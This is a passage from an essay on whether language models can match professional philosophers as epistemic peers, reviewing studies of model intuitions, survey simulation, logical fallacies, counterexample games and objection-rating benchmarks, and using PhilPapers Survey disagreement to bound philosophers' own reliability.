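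One reply to Kaufman is that philosophers report their intuitions in print. For example, a woman looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time. Her belief is true and she has good reason for it, but most philosophers who discuss such cases say that she doesn't know what time it is. Many books and articles report this reaction, and models can easily repeat it. If the evidence against the theory that knowledge is justified true belief is that competent people react this way, a model has that evidence.

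If the evidence is the intuition itself, however, someone who reads a report of the intuition doesn't thereby gain the evidence. King made this point about Peter and David, who can't share their intuitions by reporting them to each other. A model would likewise lack the intuitions of every philosopher it had read, and on Kaufman's view it would have none of its own to weigh against them.

The difference between having an intuition and knowing about it should matter most for new cases. Someone who has read a thousand reviews of a restaurant may judge its usual dishes better than someone who has eaten there once. But when the chef invents a dish, the diner can taste it, while the reader has to guess from similar dishes. Similarly, a philosopher who makes up a case can consult her own reaction, while a model has to extrapolate from what people have written about other cases. The model might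 extrapolate very well, and researchers could check by asking people about the new case. They would learn how well the model predicts human reactions, but not whether those reactions are any guide to the truth. Experiments on philosophers' own intuitions bear on that question.

Published reports are also a skewed sample of intuitions. A philosopher who publishes a counterexample normally shares the intuition behind it, and people who don't share it seldom write an article to say so. A model trained on such articles could easily overestimate how common the intuition is. Philosophers who rely on the literature run the same risk, but they can ask a class of students whether they share the intuition.

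Kaufman's argument doesn't apply to a good deal of philosophy. One commenter on his post points out that logic and parts of metaphysics and the philosophy of science are about proving things. Another, A. B. Jimenez-Cordero, suggests that even if philosophers never settle which theories are true, as Kaufman believes, they still learn which arguments fail and why. His examples include Hilary Putnam's Super-Spartans, imaginary people who feel pain but have trained themselves never to show it. They are a problem for behaviourism, the theory that being in pain is behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways. Jimenez-Cordero expects AI to excel at working out which objections damage which versions of a theory, since he thinks the work is largely mechanical and the main difficulty is the number of combinations. Feeling pain may help someone think of the Super-Spartans, but it isn't obviously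 necessary for seeing why they are a problem for behaviourism.

### Insight that nobody can write down

Some evidence might be missing from print because the person who has it can't put it into words. Peter van Inwagen holds three philosophical theses that David Lewis rejected, including the thesis that free will is incompatible with determinism. Lewis was among the most formidable philosophers of his time, and he understood every argument van Inwagen could offer. In *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything on Insufficient Evidence?* (1996), van Inwagen says he is confident that he is right and justified, but doesn't know how he can be. His best guess is that he has some insight into these theses that Lewis lacks, and that he can't communicate it, since he has already done all he can to do so.

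Van Inwagen contrasts this insight with evidence "in the courtroom and laboratory sense", such as photographs, sworn statements and meter readings. He also counts arguments as public evidence, if an argument is just a text that anyone can read. Public evidence of this kind is roughly what a model gets from its training data.

The Overcoming Bias blog post *Reasonable Disagreement* gives a fuller argument on van Inwagen's behalf. The argument is that philosophers have no consensus on many important questions, and the beliefs they can communicate to one another don't adequately explain why they disagree, so some of their beliefs must be incommunicable. The second premise is doubtful, because people who share all their arguments can still weigh them differently, and some may weigh them badly. Kenyon thinks the profession's attitudes to genius and raw intelligence probably make such mistakes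 easier to overlook. If van Inwagen had disagreed with a less celebrated colleague, a mistake might have seemed a more natural explanation than a hidden insight.

If van Inwagen does have such an insight, a model trained only on texts wouldn't acquire it from his books, but Lewis didn't either. The model would therefore have less evidence about free will than van Inwagen, but perhaps no less than Lewis. The texts also wouldn't show it which of the two had the insight, because Lewis could have made the same claim in the same words. Van Inwagen's suggestion is thus at most a reason to rank models below the philosophers who have the insight, not below philosophers in general.

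The gap needn't be permanent. Van Inwagen later explained that he requires only that a person can't articulate the evidence at a given time, so someone might still articulate it eventually. Future models could then learn it from print.

A model may also have grounds that it can't put into words, and the reasons it writes out may not be the ones that produced its verdict. If a philosopher such as van Inwagen may appeal to an insight that he can't express, it seems that a model's defenders could make the same appeal on its behalf. Most people would answer that an unexplained verdict from a model deserves trust only if the model has a good record, and it seems fair to apply the same standard to van Inwagen.

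### Knowing what other philosophers think

Other philosophers' opinions are evidence of a different sort, because they bear on how good the arguments are. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), a post on a news site for the profession, calls this evidence about evidence. An expert's written defence of a view is some sign that the view is worth thinking about, and the post claims it is a better sign than the same text from a language model would be. Acceptance by a leading journal is a further sign, since several experts have judged the article worthy. Models learn some of this from their training texts, which often record who defended which view and where, but they could still have a distorted picture of what philosophers believe.

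Shi and Haupt tested this picture by having models answer the PhilPapers Survey as real philosophers. They collected the public profiles of 277 philosophers and those philosophers' answers to the survey's 100 questions. In each prompt, they told the model that it was a professional philosopher with a certain post, doctorate, specialisms and interests, and asked for that person's answer to one question. The models were GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, three small open models, and a version of one of these, Llama, with extra training on philosophers' survey answers. The models were simulating other people, so their answers don't show how they would respond if asked for their own views.

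The simulated philosophers agreed with one another more than the human philosophers did. Shi and Haupt scored answers from 0 for "reject" to 1 for "accept", with "agnostic" at 0.5. The variance of the answers to a question, averaged over all questions, was 0.062 for the humans and between 0.026 and 0.043 for the models. The corresponding standard deviations are about 0.25 for the humans, which is the distance between "accept" and "lean towards", and 0.16 to 0.21 for the models. Claude gave all its simulated philosophers the same answer on ten questions.

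Models also exaggerated how far specialists in a field agree. In the full survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason. The gap averaged 69 points in the models' simulations. Four models also made philosophers of biology more likely than others, by 43 points on average, to hold that a person's identity over time is a biological matter, although there was no significant difference in the full survey. The models may have been matching the word "biology" in the profile with the word "biological" in the answer. Shi and Haupt found that GPT-5.1 did reproduce one large gap that is real. In the philosophy of religion, 78% of specialists accept theism, a far higher share than among other philosophers.

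Some of the exaggeration may come from the design. Shi and Haupt used a setting that removes randomness, so a model always gives the answer it rates most likely. Suppose 60% of specialists and 40% of other philosophers accept a view. A forecaster who knows these figures but must name the most likely answer for each person will say that every specialist accepts the view and nobody else does. The gap grows from 20 points to 100, and the disagreement within each group disappears. This could explain part of the low variance and part of the result about ancient philosophy. It doesn't explain the result about philosophers of biology well, because a forecaster who knew that the two groups hold similar views would usually give the same answer for both.

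Shi and Haupt found that accuracy varied by field. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical distance between a simulated answer and the real one was 0.19 in the philosophy of science, 0.22 in decision theory, 0.27 in applied ethics and 0.37 in the philosophy of religion. The decision theory figure rests on only three questions and the religion figure on four. Religion is also harder to predict because philosophers disagree about it more. On arguments for theism, the variance of the philosophers' answers was 0.17, so predicting the average answer for every philosopher would have given a typical error of about 0.41 (the square root of the variance). The models' error was 0.45, which suggests that using the profiles made their predictions less accurate on that question.

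Shi and Haupt also compared which views go together. Among human philosophers, for example, those who think that the mind is physical tend to be atheists. The links between the models' views barely resembled the human ones, with a correlation of 0.16 at best, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is weaker evidence of a real difference than it seems, because the philosophers had skipped 81% of the questions. If they skipped them independently of one another, only about ten people would have answered both questions in a typical pair (0.19 × 0.19 × 277). Links estimated from so few people are very noisy, so even a perfect simulation would have matched them badly. The missing answers also leave fewer than five specialists in some of the comparisons within the sample, so the full survey is the better guide there.

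The extra training on survey answers brought the overall strength of the links closer to the human level, but the retrained Llama gave all its simulated philosophers the same answer on 15 questions.

Daily Nous' *An AI Analyzes Philosophers' Discussion of AI* (2026) describes an informal experiment in which Kelly Truelove had ChatGPT predict how philosophers would comment on the announcement of PhilLit. ChatGPT predicted a mix of curiosity, cautious optimism and scepticism about the tool's reliability. The real comments didn't match, and in several of the longest, commenters asked why a philosopher would want to hand over reading at all.

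We don't know how philosophers would have done on either task. Shi and Haupt didn't ask any philosophers to fill in a colleague's survey from a profile. Kaufman's post gives a small reason to doubt that they would do well. He calls functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by what they do, a "dead letter" that AI has revived, and a commenter replies that it was the most popular view on its topic in the PhilPapers Survey. A model that can look up the survey would have avoided that mistake. So models' knowledge of the profession is imperfect, but nobody has shown that it is worse than an ordinary philosopher's.

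### Two questions compared

A question from formal decision theory comes close to meeting the evidence condition. The economist Maurice Allais described two choices between gambles:

| Choice | Option | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| First | B | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Second | C | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Second | D | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

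Many people prefer A to B and D to C. The question is whether someone with both preferences could be maximising expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their chances. Let nothing have a utility of 0, and write u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of $1 million and $5 million. Preferring A to B requires:

u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.89u₁, and therefore 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅

Preferring D to C requires:

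0.10u₅ > 0.11u₁

These can't both be true, so the answer is no. The evidence consists of the table, the definition and some algebra, all of which a model has as fully as any philosopher. A seminar or a flash of insight might help someone find the proof, but checking it requires neither. The condition is harder to apply to the question of whether the two preferences are irrational, because many people defend them by citing the appeal of a guaranteed million, which makes intuitions part of the evidence again.

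One question about the value of experience is whether enough mild headaches, spread over a long enough life, could be worse than an hour of agony. There is a well-known argument that they could. An hour of agony seems less bad than many hours of slightly milder pain, which seem less bad than many more hours of still milder pain, and so on down to the headaches. If "worse than" is transitive, enough headaches are worse than the agony. A model can state this argument and the standard replies to it.

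Philosophers who reject the conclusion often do so because of how bad agony seems to them, and they may be relying on memories of pain. If such a memory is evidence of how bad agony is, a model without feelings has only descriptions of that evidence. But if the relevant evidence is what people say after having had both kinds of pain, a model may have more of it than any philosopher. Philosophers disagree about which of these is right, so it is doubtful whether even a model that could recall everything published on the subject would meet the condition. A philosopher who has never felt anything worse than a toothache also depends on other people's descriptions of agony, though she can at least extrapolate from the toothache.

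## How well do language models reason about philosophy?

Kelly's other condition is that peers are equally competent at assessing their evidence. In philosophy this takes several skills, and a person can have one without the others. Suppose a philosopher defines lying as saying something you don't believe. If lying is always wrong, it follows that an actor does wrong whenever she speaks a line she doesn't believe. Checking that this follows is one skill, and thinking of the actor as a counterexample to the definition is another. The philosopher might then repair the definition by adding that a liar intends to deceive. If someone objects that nobody can be certain of another person's intentions, the philosopher has to judge whether this undermines the new definition. She might also propose a new theory, such as one on which lying has nothing to do with deception.

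Models could easily be good at some of these tasks and bad at others, because developers find it easiest to train them on problems whose answers a program can check, such as proofs in formal logic. A program can't check whether an objection to utilitarianism is good.

### Checking whether a conclusion follows

An argument is valid if its premises can't all be true while its conclusion is false. People often misjudge whether an argument is valid. Suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Suppose also that Sally has a king. It doesn't follow that Mary has an ace, because John could have a queen and someone else a jack while Sally also has a king. But about 60% of people in earlier experiments said that it does follow.

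Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, started from a psychological theory of such mistakes, which holds that people treat an "or" sentence as a question with several possible answers. When new information seems to match one answer, people keep it and drop the others too early. Sally's king matches the first alternative, so they forget about John. Richardson and colleagues used software to generate 383 problems on which the theory predicts a fallacy, and gave them to 38 models, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7.

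Models that ranked higher on a public leaderboard were no more accurate on these problems, but a larger share of their mistakes were the ones the theory predicts for people. This correlation was fairly weak (0.36) but unlikely to be due to chance. Reversing the order of the premises made many of the models commit fewer fallacies, and premise order also affects people's reasoning.

Every problem in this set was designed to trick the reasoner, so the results don't show how often models misjudge ordinary arguments. The models tested are also old, and those that reason before answering could use only about 2,400 tokens to do so. But if models do make the same mistakes as people, a model may agree with a philosopher's fallacious argument for the same bad reason she does, so its errors would not be independent of hers.

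Newer models do much better on simple logic when they have room to work through a problem. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave models a shuffled list of comparisons, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asked whether one person was in front of another. Each problem had a second version that restated some of the comparisons in reverse, such as "Bob is behind Amy". GPT-4.1 was right about 98% of the time when the list described four people. When the list described 1,024 people, it got both versions right in only 57% of pairs. It also did worse when "left" and "right" replaced "in front" and "behind", answering yes to 78% of the original questions although yes was correct for only half of them.

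On lists of 4 to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 averaged 77.1% correct with no written reasoning, 97.7% with a little and 99.9% with a lot. In a separate test with lists of 2,048 people, it got 94% of the original versions right but only 65% of the reworded ones, even with a lot of reasoning.

That failure probably matters little for philosophy, since hardly any philosophical argument has two thousand premises. The successes are also less impressive than they look, because a model could get a perfect score without combining any two premises. The questions were always about the two people at the ends of the line, and a single sentence that mentions Amy is enough to show which end she is at.

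Philosophers seldom present their arguments as numbered lists, so a reader usually has to identify the premises before checking whether the conclusion follows. There is little evidence on how well language models do this. *ArgBench* (2026) found that three mid-sized open models (Mistral, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3) were good at spotting personal attacks and at identifying the unstated assumption that connects a reason to a claim, but worse at rating the quality of arguments. In Riet Lab's *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, scores for reconstructing published moral arguments levelled off at around 0.5, and extra context barely helped once a model had the relevant paragraph. The lab read the reasoning of one model, Claude Opus 4.5, and found no sign that it refused to engage with theories it was biased against. The lab also suspected that the task's design lowered scores, so the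 result is hard to interpret.

### Finding counterexamples

Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, tested the skill of finding counterexamples to definitions, which philosophers have practised since Plato. In the *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice is paying back what you owe, and Socrates asks whether you should return a weapon to a friend who has since gone mad. Graduate students sometimes play this as a game: one person defines a concept, another offers a counterexample, and the first repairs the definition.

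Drucker, a philosopher, wrote simple starting definitions of 20 concepts, including friend, game, sandwich, lying and forgiving. One copy of a model then had to describe a realistic case that the definition got wrong, a second copy revised the definition, and the cycle repeated. In the first version, Claude Opus 4.5 did both steps, with six runs of ten cycles per concept, for a total of 1,200 cycles. In a second version, each step went at random to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.0 Flash, and each run lasted 50 cycles, for a total of 6,000.

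Drucker, Mahowald (a linguist) and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 of the counterexamples that Opus had produced in the first few rounds. A counterexample succeeds if the definition includes something it should exclude, or excludes something it should include. The five judges accepted 32% of the counterexamples on average, while Opus, acting as judge, accepted 60% of the same ones.

Opus gave a successful counterexample to the definition of a game as an activity done for fun. It described a professional poker player who is stressed and not enjoying himself at all, and everyone agreed that he is still playing a game. Another counterexample, to a definition on which neighbours live close to each other, failed. Opus described a rural family whose nearest neighbours are two miles away, but all the judges, including Opus itself, replied that two miles can count as close in the countryside.

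When Opus disagreed with the human judges, it was usually more lenient than they were. Five people each judged 60 cases, and Opus disagreed with 108 of their 300 judgements. In 96 of these disagreements, Opus accepted a counterexample that the person rejected, and in the other 12 it rejected one that the person accepted. Opus had produced the cases itself, which may have made it more lenient.

If we set the leniency aside, Opus agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other. On average, two people gave the same verdict 68% of the time, and a person and Opus did so 64% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, averaged 0.27 between two people and 0.33 between a person and Opus. Both figures are low. For example, when Opus objected to a definition of accusing with the case of a mother who tells her child "You left the milk out again", three of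 the five people thought the case succeeded and two didn't.

The people also weren't obviously right every time they outvoted the model. Opus proposed children's make-believe with no fixed rules as an example of a game. Four of the five people said it isn't a game, and the fifth thought it plausibly is. Opus accepted it as a game, citing psychologists, game theorists and ordinary usage. Ordinary usage does seem to support Opus, since people often talk about games of make-believe.

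Drucker and Mahowald didn't ask any people to write counterexamples under the same conditions, so there is no human success rate to compare with Opus's 32%. If graduate students had written 60 cases against the same definitions, the judges might have accepted 80% of them or 40%. The experiment therefore shows that many of Opus's counterexamples fail, but not that Opus is worse than a philosopher at finding counterexamples.

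### Repairing a definition

A good repair deals with the counterexample without causing new problems. Drucker and Mahowald had Opus score the definitions from the mixed games from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for conciseness. Accuracy rose modestly over the first two rounds and then stopped improving. Conciseness fell from 4.9 to 1.7 over the 50 rounds, as the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Many of the long definitions were close to lists of special cases, although the models were instructed not to merely list exceptions. Showing the models all the earlier rounds made no difference.

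The counterexamples also got worse. In the mixed games, Opus accepted 48% of them at the start and 9% at the end. When Opus played against itself, it accepted 69% of its first counterexamples and 17% to 30% of those from later rounds. People accepted only about half as many as Opus did, so the true rates may well be lower.

The decline is more likely to have come from bad counterexamples leading to bad revisions than from the definitions improving. Improvement would cause some decline, because a perfect definition has no counterexamples, but the accuracy scores had stopped rising by then, so it can't be the main explanation. The instructions required a counterexample and a revision in every round. If the objection is that a rural family has no near neighbours, a philosopher can reply that the definition already handles the case. A model told to revise will probably add a clause about the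 countryside, which makes the definition longer but no better. The experiment therefore shows how models perform when they have to keep producing counterexamples and revisions, and a model that could reject an objection or stop might do better.

Some definitions kept changing back and forth. When Opus played against itself, it added or dropped the requirement that an expert understand principles, and not just know facts, about four times per game. In contrast, nearly every definition of forgiving included giving up resentment. Drucker and Mahowald suggest that some concepts are harder to define than others, and that models may do better on concepts such as lying and knowledge because philosophers have written so much about them.

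Drucker and Mahowald contrast these results with how philosophers have improved their theories of causation. The comparison is uneven, as they acknowledge. The profession has had decades, thousands of members and the freedom to abandon a theory and start again. Philosophers have also responded to cases like the stopped clock with some very long definitions of knowledge.

### Judging objections

The largest body of evidence is about how well models judge objections that someone else has written. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) aims to measure reasoning about "conceptual" questions, which have no accessible right answer and no agreed method for settling them, but on which people can make progress by arguing. Its approach relies on the claim that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, particularly when the arguments come with some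 context.

For example, nobody has shown whether utilitarianism is true. But suppose Alice defends it and Bob objects that it gives strange results when the amount of happiness is infinite. If Alice has said she is only talking about finite cases, both sides can agree that Bob's objection is nearly irrelevant. If she hasn't, they can agree that it is fair, though less central than the objection that consequences aren't all that matters.

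The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. About half of the critiques were the work of language models. Six people supplied 1,458 ratings in total, and Cooper alone supplied 946 of them. Each rating has seven scores from 0 to 1. The following example, about what philosophers call the is-ought gap, shows what they mean. Many philosophers hold that no claim about what someone ought to do follows from purely factual premises. One text in the dataset argues that they are wrong:

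1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid, and both premises look factual. One critique in the dataset objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Here are the scores that three of the experts gave this objection, next to those from Claude Opus 4:

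| Score | What it measures | Experts | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the argument would suffer if the claims under attack were false | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Strength | How far the objection refutes those claims | 0.00 to 0.10 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | How much of the objection is true | 0.00 to 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can tell what it means | 1.00 | 1.0 |
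| Dead weight | How much of it is padding | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Overall | How good it is as a whole | 0.00 to 0.05 | 0.9 |

The objection is bad because the first premise only describes what someone believes. "Tom believes there is a burglar downstairs" can be true even if the house is empty. Similarly, a person who thinks that nobody has any moral obligations can accept that Aunt Dahlia believes in one. Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning that the premise describes a belief, but then concluded that the premise "smuggles in" a moral claim through the content of that belief. It called the objection excellent and associated it with a well-known fallacy. Cooper and colleagues say this failure is typical of models, since Opus 4 reached the wrong answer without much thinking.

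Another critique in the dataset is aimed at the second premise. The argument works only if that premise implies that whenever Aunt Dahlia thinks someone ought to do something, they ought to do it, which is a moral claim. The three experts scored this critique between 0.95 and 1.00 overall, but its score is more open to dispute than the first critique's. A philosopher could reply that the second premise is only about how accurate one woman's beliefs are, and is no more a moral claim than saying that an encyclopedia contains no errors. The first critique is much harder to defend.

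### How far experts and models agree

Cooper and colleagues measure the distance between two sets of scores with a weighted average. Here |overall| stands for the difference between the two overall scores, and likewise for the rest:

distance = 0.5 × |overall| + 0.2 × |centrality × strength| + 0.1 × |clarity| + 0.1 × |correctness| + 0.05 × |dead weight| + 0.05 × |single issue|

They multiply centrality by strength because it is often unclear whether an objection refutes a minor claim or fails to refute a major one. They use a simpler formula for objections that are too unclear to assess. In the Aunt Dahlia case, Cooper gave the bad objection 0 for strength, correctness and overall quality. The distance between her scores and Opus 4's is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.73. Opus 4's average distance from her over the whole dataset was 0.242, so this was an unusually large mistake.

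GPT-5, the best model at the time, came fairly close to the experts at rating critiques but didn't match them. On 209 critiques that Oesterheld and Cooper had both rated, Oesterheld's average distance from Cooper's first ratings was 0.139, while GPT-5's was 0.208. Two other raters were also clearly closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was.

As a further check, four to six people independently rated a random sample of 52 critiques from the dataset, then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours. Their instructions were to change a score only for a reason, not just because others disagreed. Nearly all large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. In one case, the raters largely agreed on a critique's strength despite holding opposite views about its conclusion, as the thesis behind the dataset would predict.

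A critique of one text in the dataset shows the limits of this thesis. The text claims that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and objects that it is odd to call only the second person unfree. Three raters gave this critique 0.70 to 0.78 overall, but Cooper gave it 0.35. How good the critique is depends on how the comparison strikes you, so judging the argument is hardly easier than judging the conclusion. Cooper and colleagues found that such clashes of intuition caused far fewer disagreements than differences over what a text meant, though they say other raters might have had a different experience.

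To rank the models, they used a second measure, which looks only at the order in which a model puts two critiques of the same text. Suppose Cooper scored one critique 0.8 and the other 0.3. A model that prefers the worse one loses 0.5, the difference between her scores. A model that rates them equally loses half of that, and a model with the right order loses nothing. These are some of the average losses over 856 pairs:

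| Model | Average loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.158 |
| Random scores | 0.173 |

GPT-5 avoided a little over half of the loss that random scores would incur. The top three models are too close to rank, since each figure is uncertain by about 0.02. Newer and larger models from the same company usually did better, so general gains in capability seem to help here too, although Cooper and colleagues had worried that training models to please users, or to be cautious, might make them worse at questioning accepted ideas.

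Extended reasoning didn't help much. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of identical or nearly identical models, in which one model produced extra "thinking" before it answered. The thinking version did better in six pairs, worse in three and the same in one, and most of the differences were small. Claude Opus 4.1's score improved from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's worsened from 0.098 to 0.112. Their best guess is that developers train this kind of thinking mainly on mathematics and code, and that the benefit doesn't carry over to philosophy. That would fit with GPT-5.4's large gains on the ordering problems, which have definite answers. Another possible explanation is that the models without "thinking" still wrote out some reasoning, as Opus 4 did about Aunt Dahlia, so the comparison only tested the effect of additional reasoning.

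Several features of the dataset make these results hard to compare with philosophers' abilities. Cooper and colleagues deliberately added model-written critiques on which their best model judges disagreed, which makes the dataset harder for models than an ordinary sample. But nearly all of the long critiques they wrote themselves are strong, while many of the model-written ones are weak, so a model could gain some points just by recognising the style. And since a perfect score means perfect agreement with the raters, a model that judged objections better than Cooper would lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with her. The test could therefore show that models match these experts, but not that they surpass them.

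### Newer models

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) extended the dataset to 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings, and tested models available on 10 August 2026. Its index combines three tests. Judging critiques counts for 60%. Another 20% depends on whether a model's stated probabilities and preferences are consistent, for example whether it ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The last 20% comes from decision-theory questions with definite answers, on which the best model scored 98%.

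Claude Opus 5 had the highest index, at 73.6. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91, because the human ratings contain some noise. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects test results, the score for judging critiques is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average rating, multiplied by 100. The estimated ceiling for this part is 85. It makes up 60% of the index, so Opus 5's correlation with the experts must be at least 0.56, even assuming perfect scores on the other two parts (0.6 × 56 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 73.6).

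Scores on the index have risen roughly linearly since late 2024. If this continues, Cooper and colleagues loosely expect the best models to approach the ceiling on judging critiques around August 2027. They ran every model at its maximum reasoning setting, so the new results don't show whether extended reasoning still makes so little difference.

The tests of the other tasks used older models. The newest model in the Counterexample Game was Claude Opus 4.5, and the fallacy test used models from early 2025 and before. It is unclear whether current models still fail in the same ways. They may do better, since scores for judging objections have improved so much. But nobody trained the models in the Counterexample Game to be strict judges, and greater general ability may not make a model less lenient.

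### Proposing something new

A counterexample can be original in a small way. When Opus 4.5 suggested that a definition of a sandwich wrongly included soup in a bread bowl, one of the human judges called the counterexample clever. Cooper and colleagues have also developed a test of whether models can come up with new objections. One model reads a text and three existing critiques, then writes a fourth. A second model rates the new critique after studying experts' ratings of the first three. They say the second model's ratings are fairly accurate, but they haven't yet added this test to the index.

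To show that a model had produced a new theory, a researcher would need to establish that nobody had proposed it before and that it was worth proposing, and philosophers can take decades to agree on whether a theory was worth proposing. The closest thing to a controlled experiment used GPT-3, a model from 2020. According to *From Text to Discovery* (2026), experts who tried to tell GPT-3's philosophical writing from that of the philosopher Daniel Dennett did better than chance but less well than expected. This is evidence that even an early model could imitate a philosopher, but a good imitation of Dennett need not contain any ideas that Dennett didn't have. More recent evidence about originality comes from publications, competitions and philosophers' impressions, or from mathematics, where a proof can show that a new result is correct.

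### Where there is a comparison with philosophers

Very few of these experiments had people and models do the same task, and fewer still used professional philosophers:

| Task | Newest model in these tests | People who did the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Checking validity | GPT-5.4 | Participants in earlier experiments, on problems like the one about Mary's ace |
| Finding counterexamples | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nobody |
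| Judging counterexamples | Claude Opus 4.5 | One academic philosopher, one linguist and three philosophy graduate students |
| Repairing definitions | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nobody |
| Judging objections | Claude Opus 5 | A small group of researchers, at least one of whom has published on decision theory |
| Proposing something new | GPT-3 | Daniel Dennett, as the author whose writing the model imitated |

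The only direct comparison with a professional philosopher working on a philosophical problem is therefore the one in which Drucker judged 60 counterexamples. It is very small, and Drucker also designed the experiment. The raters of the objections are experts in the kind of argument they judged, but Cooper and colleagues describe them as conceptual researchers and don't present them as a sample of professional philosophers. Professors of ethics or metaphysics might agree with the raters less than the raters agree with one another.

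Both comparisons test the ability to judge existing work. They suggest that models are only somewhat less reliable judges than trained people, though they judge bad counterexamples too favourably. There is no comparable evidence for finding counterexamples, repairing theories or proposing new ones, which are a large part of what professional philosophers do. An experiment on finding counterexamples, at least, would be easy to run. Philosophers could write cases against the same 20 definitions, and judges could assess them alongside the models' cases without knowing who wrote which.

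## How reliable are professional philosophers themselves?

Whether a language model ranks above or below philosophers depends on how often each is right. Nobody has an answer key for working out either figure. But philosophers disagree with one another, and that alone limits how reliable they can be on average. Researchers have also tested experimentally whether philosophers' judgements shift with details that shouldn't matter.

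### What philosophers believe

The best record of philosophers' opinions is the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which Shi and Haupt used to test how accurately models represent philosophers' views. Bourget and Chalmers (2023, *Philosophers on Philosophy*) invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them at departments in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. Here are the results for five central questions. The percentages combine people who accept an answer with those who lean towards it, and leave out anyone who skipped the question or didn't know the issue well enough.

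| Question | Most popular answer | Alternatives | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does God exist? | No: 66.9% | Yes: 18.9% | 14.0% |
| Are there moral facts (moral realism)? | Yes: 62.1% | No: 26.1% | 11.8% |
| Do we have free will? | Yes, and determinism wouldn't rule it out: 59.2% | Yes, but determinism would rule it out: 18.8%; no: 11.2% | 11.4% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes: 51.9% | No: 32.1% | 15.9% |
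| What should you do in Newcomb's problem? | Take both boxes: 39.0% | Take one box: 31.2% | 30.2% |

In Newcomb's problem, an open box holds $1,000 and a closed box holds either $1 million or nothing. A very reliable predictor put the million in the closed box only if she expected you to take just that box. "Other" includes people who were undecided or preferred an answer that wasn't on the list.

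The respondents weren't a random sample of the profession. Specialists in metaphysics, epistemology and related fields were over-represented by about half, and men were slightly over-represented. But when Bourget and Chalmers corrected for specialism and gender, few results changed by more than three percentage points.

The questions aren't a random sample of philosophy either. Philosophers spend little time debating what they regard as settled, so a list of familiar debates makes them look more divided than they are. Even on this list, 79.5% accept or lean towards the view that there is an external world and we can know about it.

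### The limit that disagreement sets

When philosophers' answers to a question exclude one another, the share of philosophers who are right can't exceed the share who hold the most popular answer. Suppose 40% give one answer, 35% give a second and 25% give a third. At most 40% of them are right, however able they are, and if the most popular answer is false, at most 35% are.

Over several questions, philosophers' average reliability can't exceed the average of those largest shares. For the five questions in the table, the limit is:

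(66.9 + 62.1 + 59.2 + 51.9 + 39.0) / 5 = 55.8%

This calculation is a little harsh because it treats everyone under "other" as having missed the right answer. If we count only the people who chose a listed answer, the largest shares rise to 78.0%, 70.4%, 66.3%, 61.8% and 55.6%, and the limit on their average accuracy across these questions rises to 66.4%.

They reach that figure only if the most popular answer is always correct. If the least popular listed answer were always correct, the average would be 29.4%. The worst case is Newcomb's problem, where the philosophers who took a side did only slightly better than chance, even if taking both boxes is correct.

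The limit applies to philosophers' answers regardless of how confident they are in them. A philosopher who leans towards taking both boxes with a credence of 0.55 hasn't made much of a mistake if she is wrong. The limit also applies only to the average, so some philosophers could be right about all five questions.

This limit on how many philosophers can be right can fail when their answers overlap. On the main theories of ethics, 37.0% favoured virtue ethics, 32.1% deontology and 30.6% consequentialism, and 18.2% fell under "other". These figures add up to more than 100% because about 15% of respondents gave a combined answer. Perhaps deontology is right about promises and virtue ethics is right about character. The limit would then be the share of respondents who hold at least one of the correct answers, which could be nearly everybody.

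If a question is ill-formed, more or fewer philosophers may be right about it than their split suggests. Two philosophers who mean different things by "free will" may both be right when one says that we have it and the other says that we don't. But if a question has no correct answer, nobody who picked an answer is right, and only those who rejected the question did well. We should then leave it out of any measure of reliability. None of this helps philosophers much in a comparison with a model, though, since a model's answer to a question with no correct answer can't be right either.

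### Do specialists do better?

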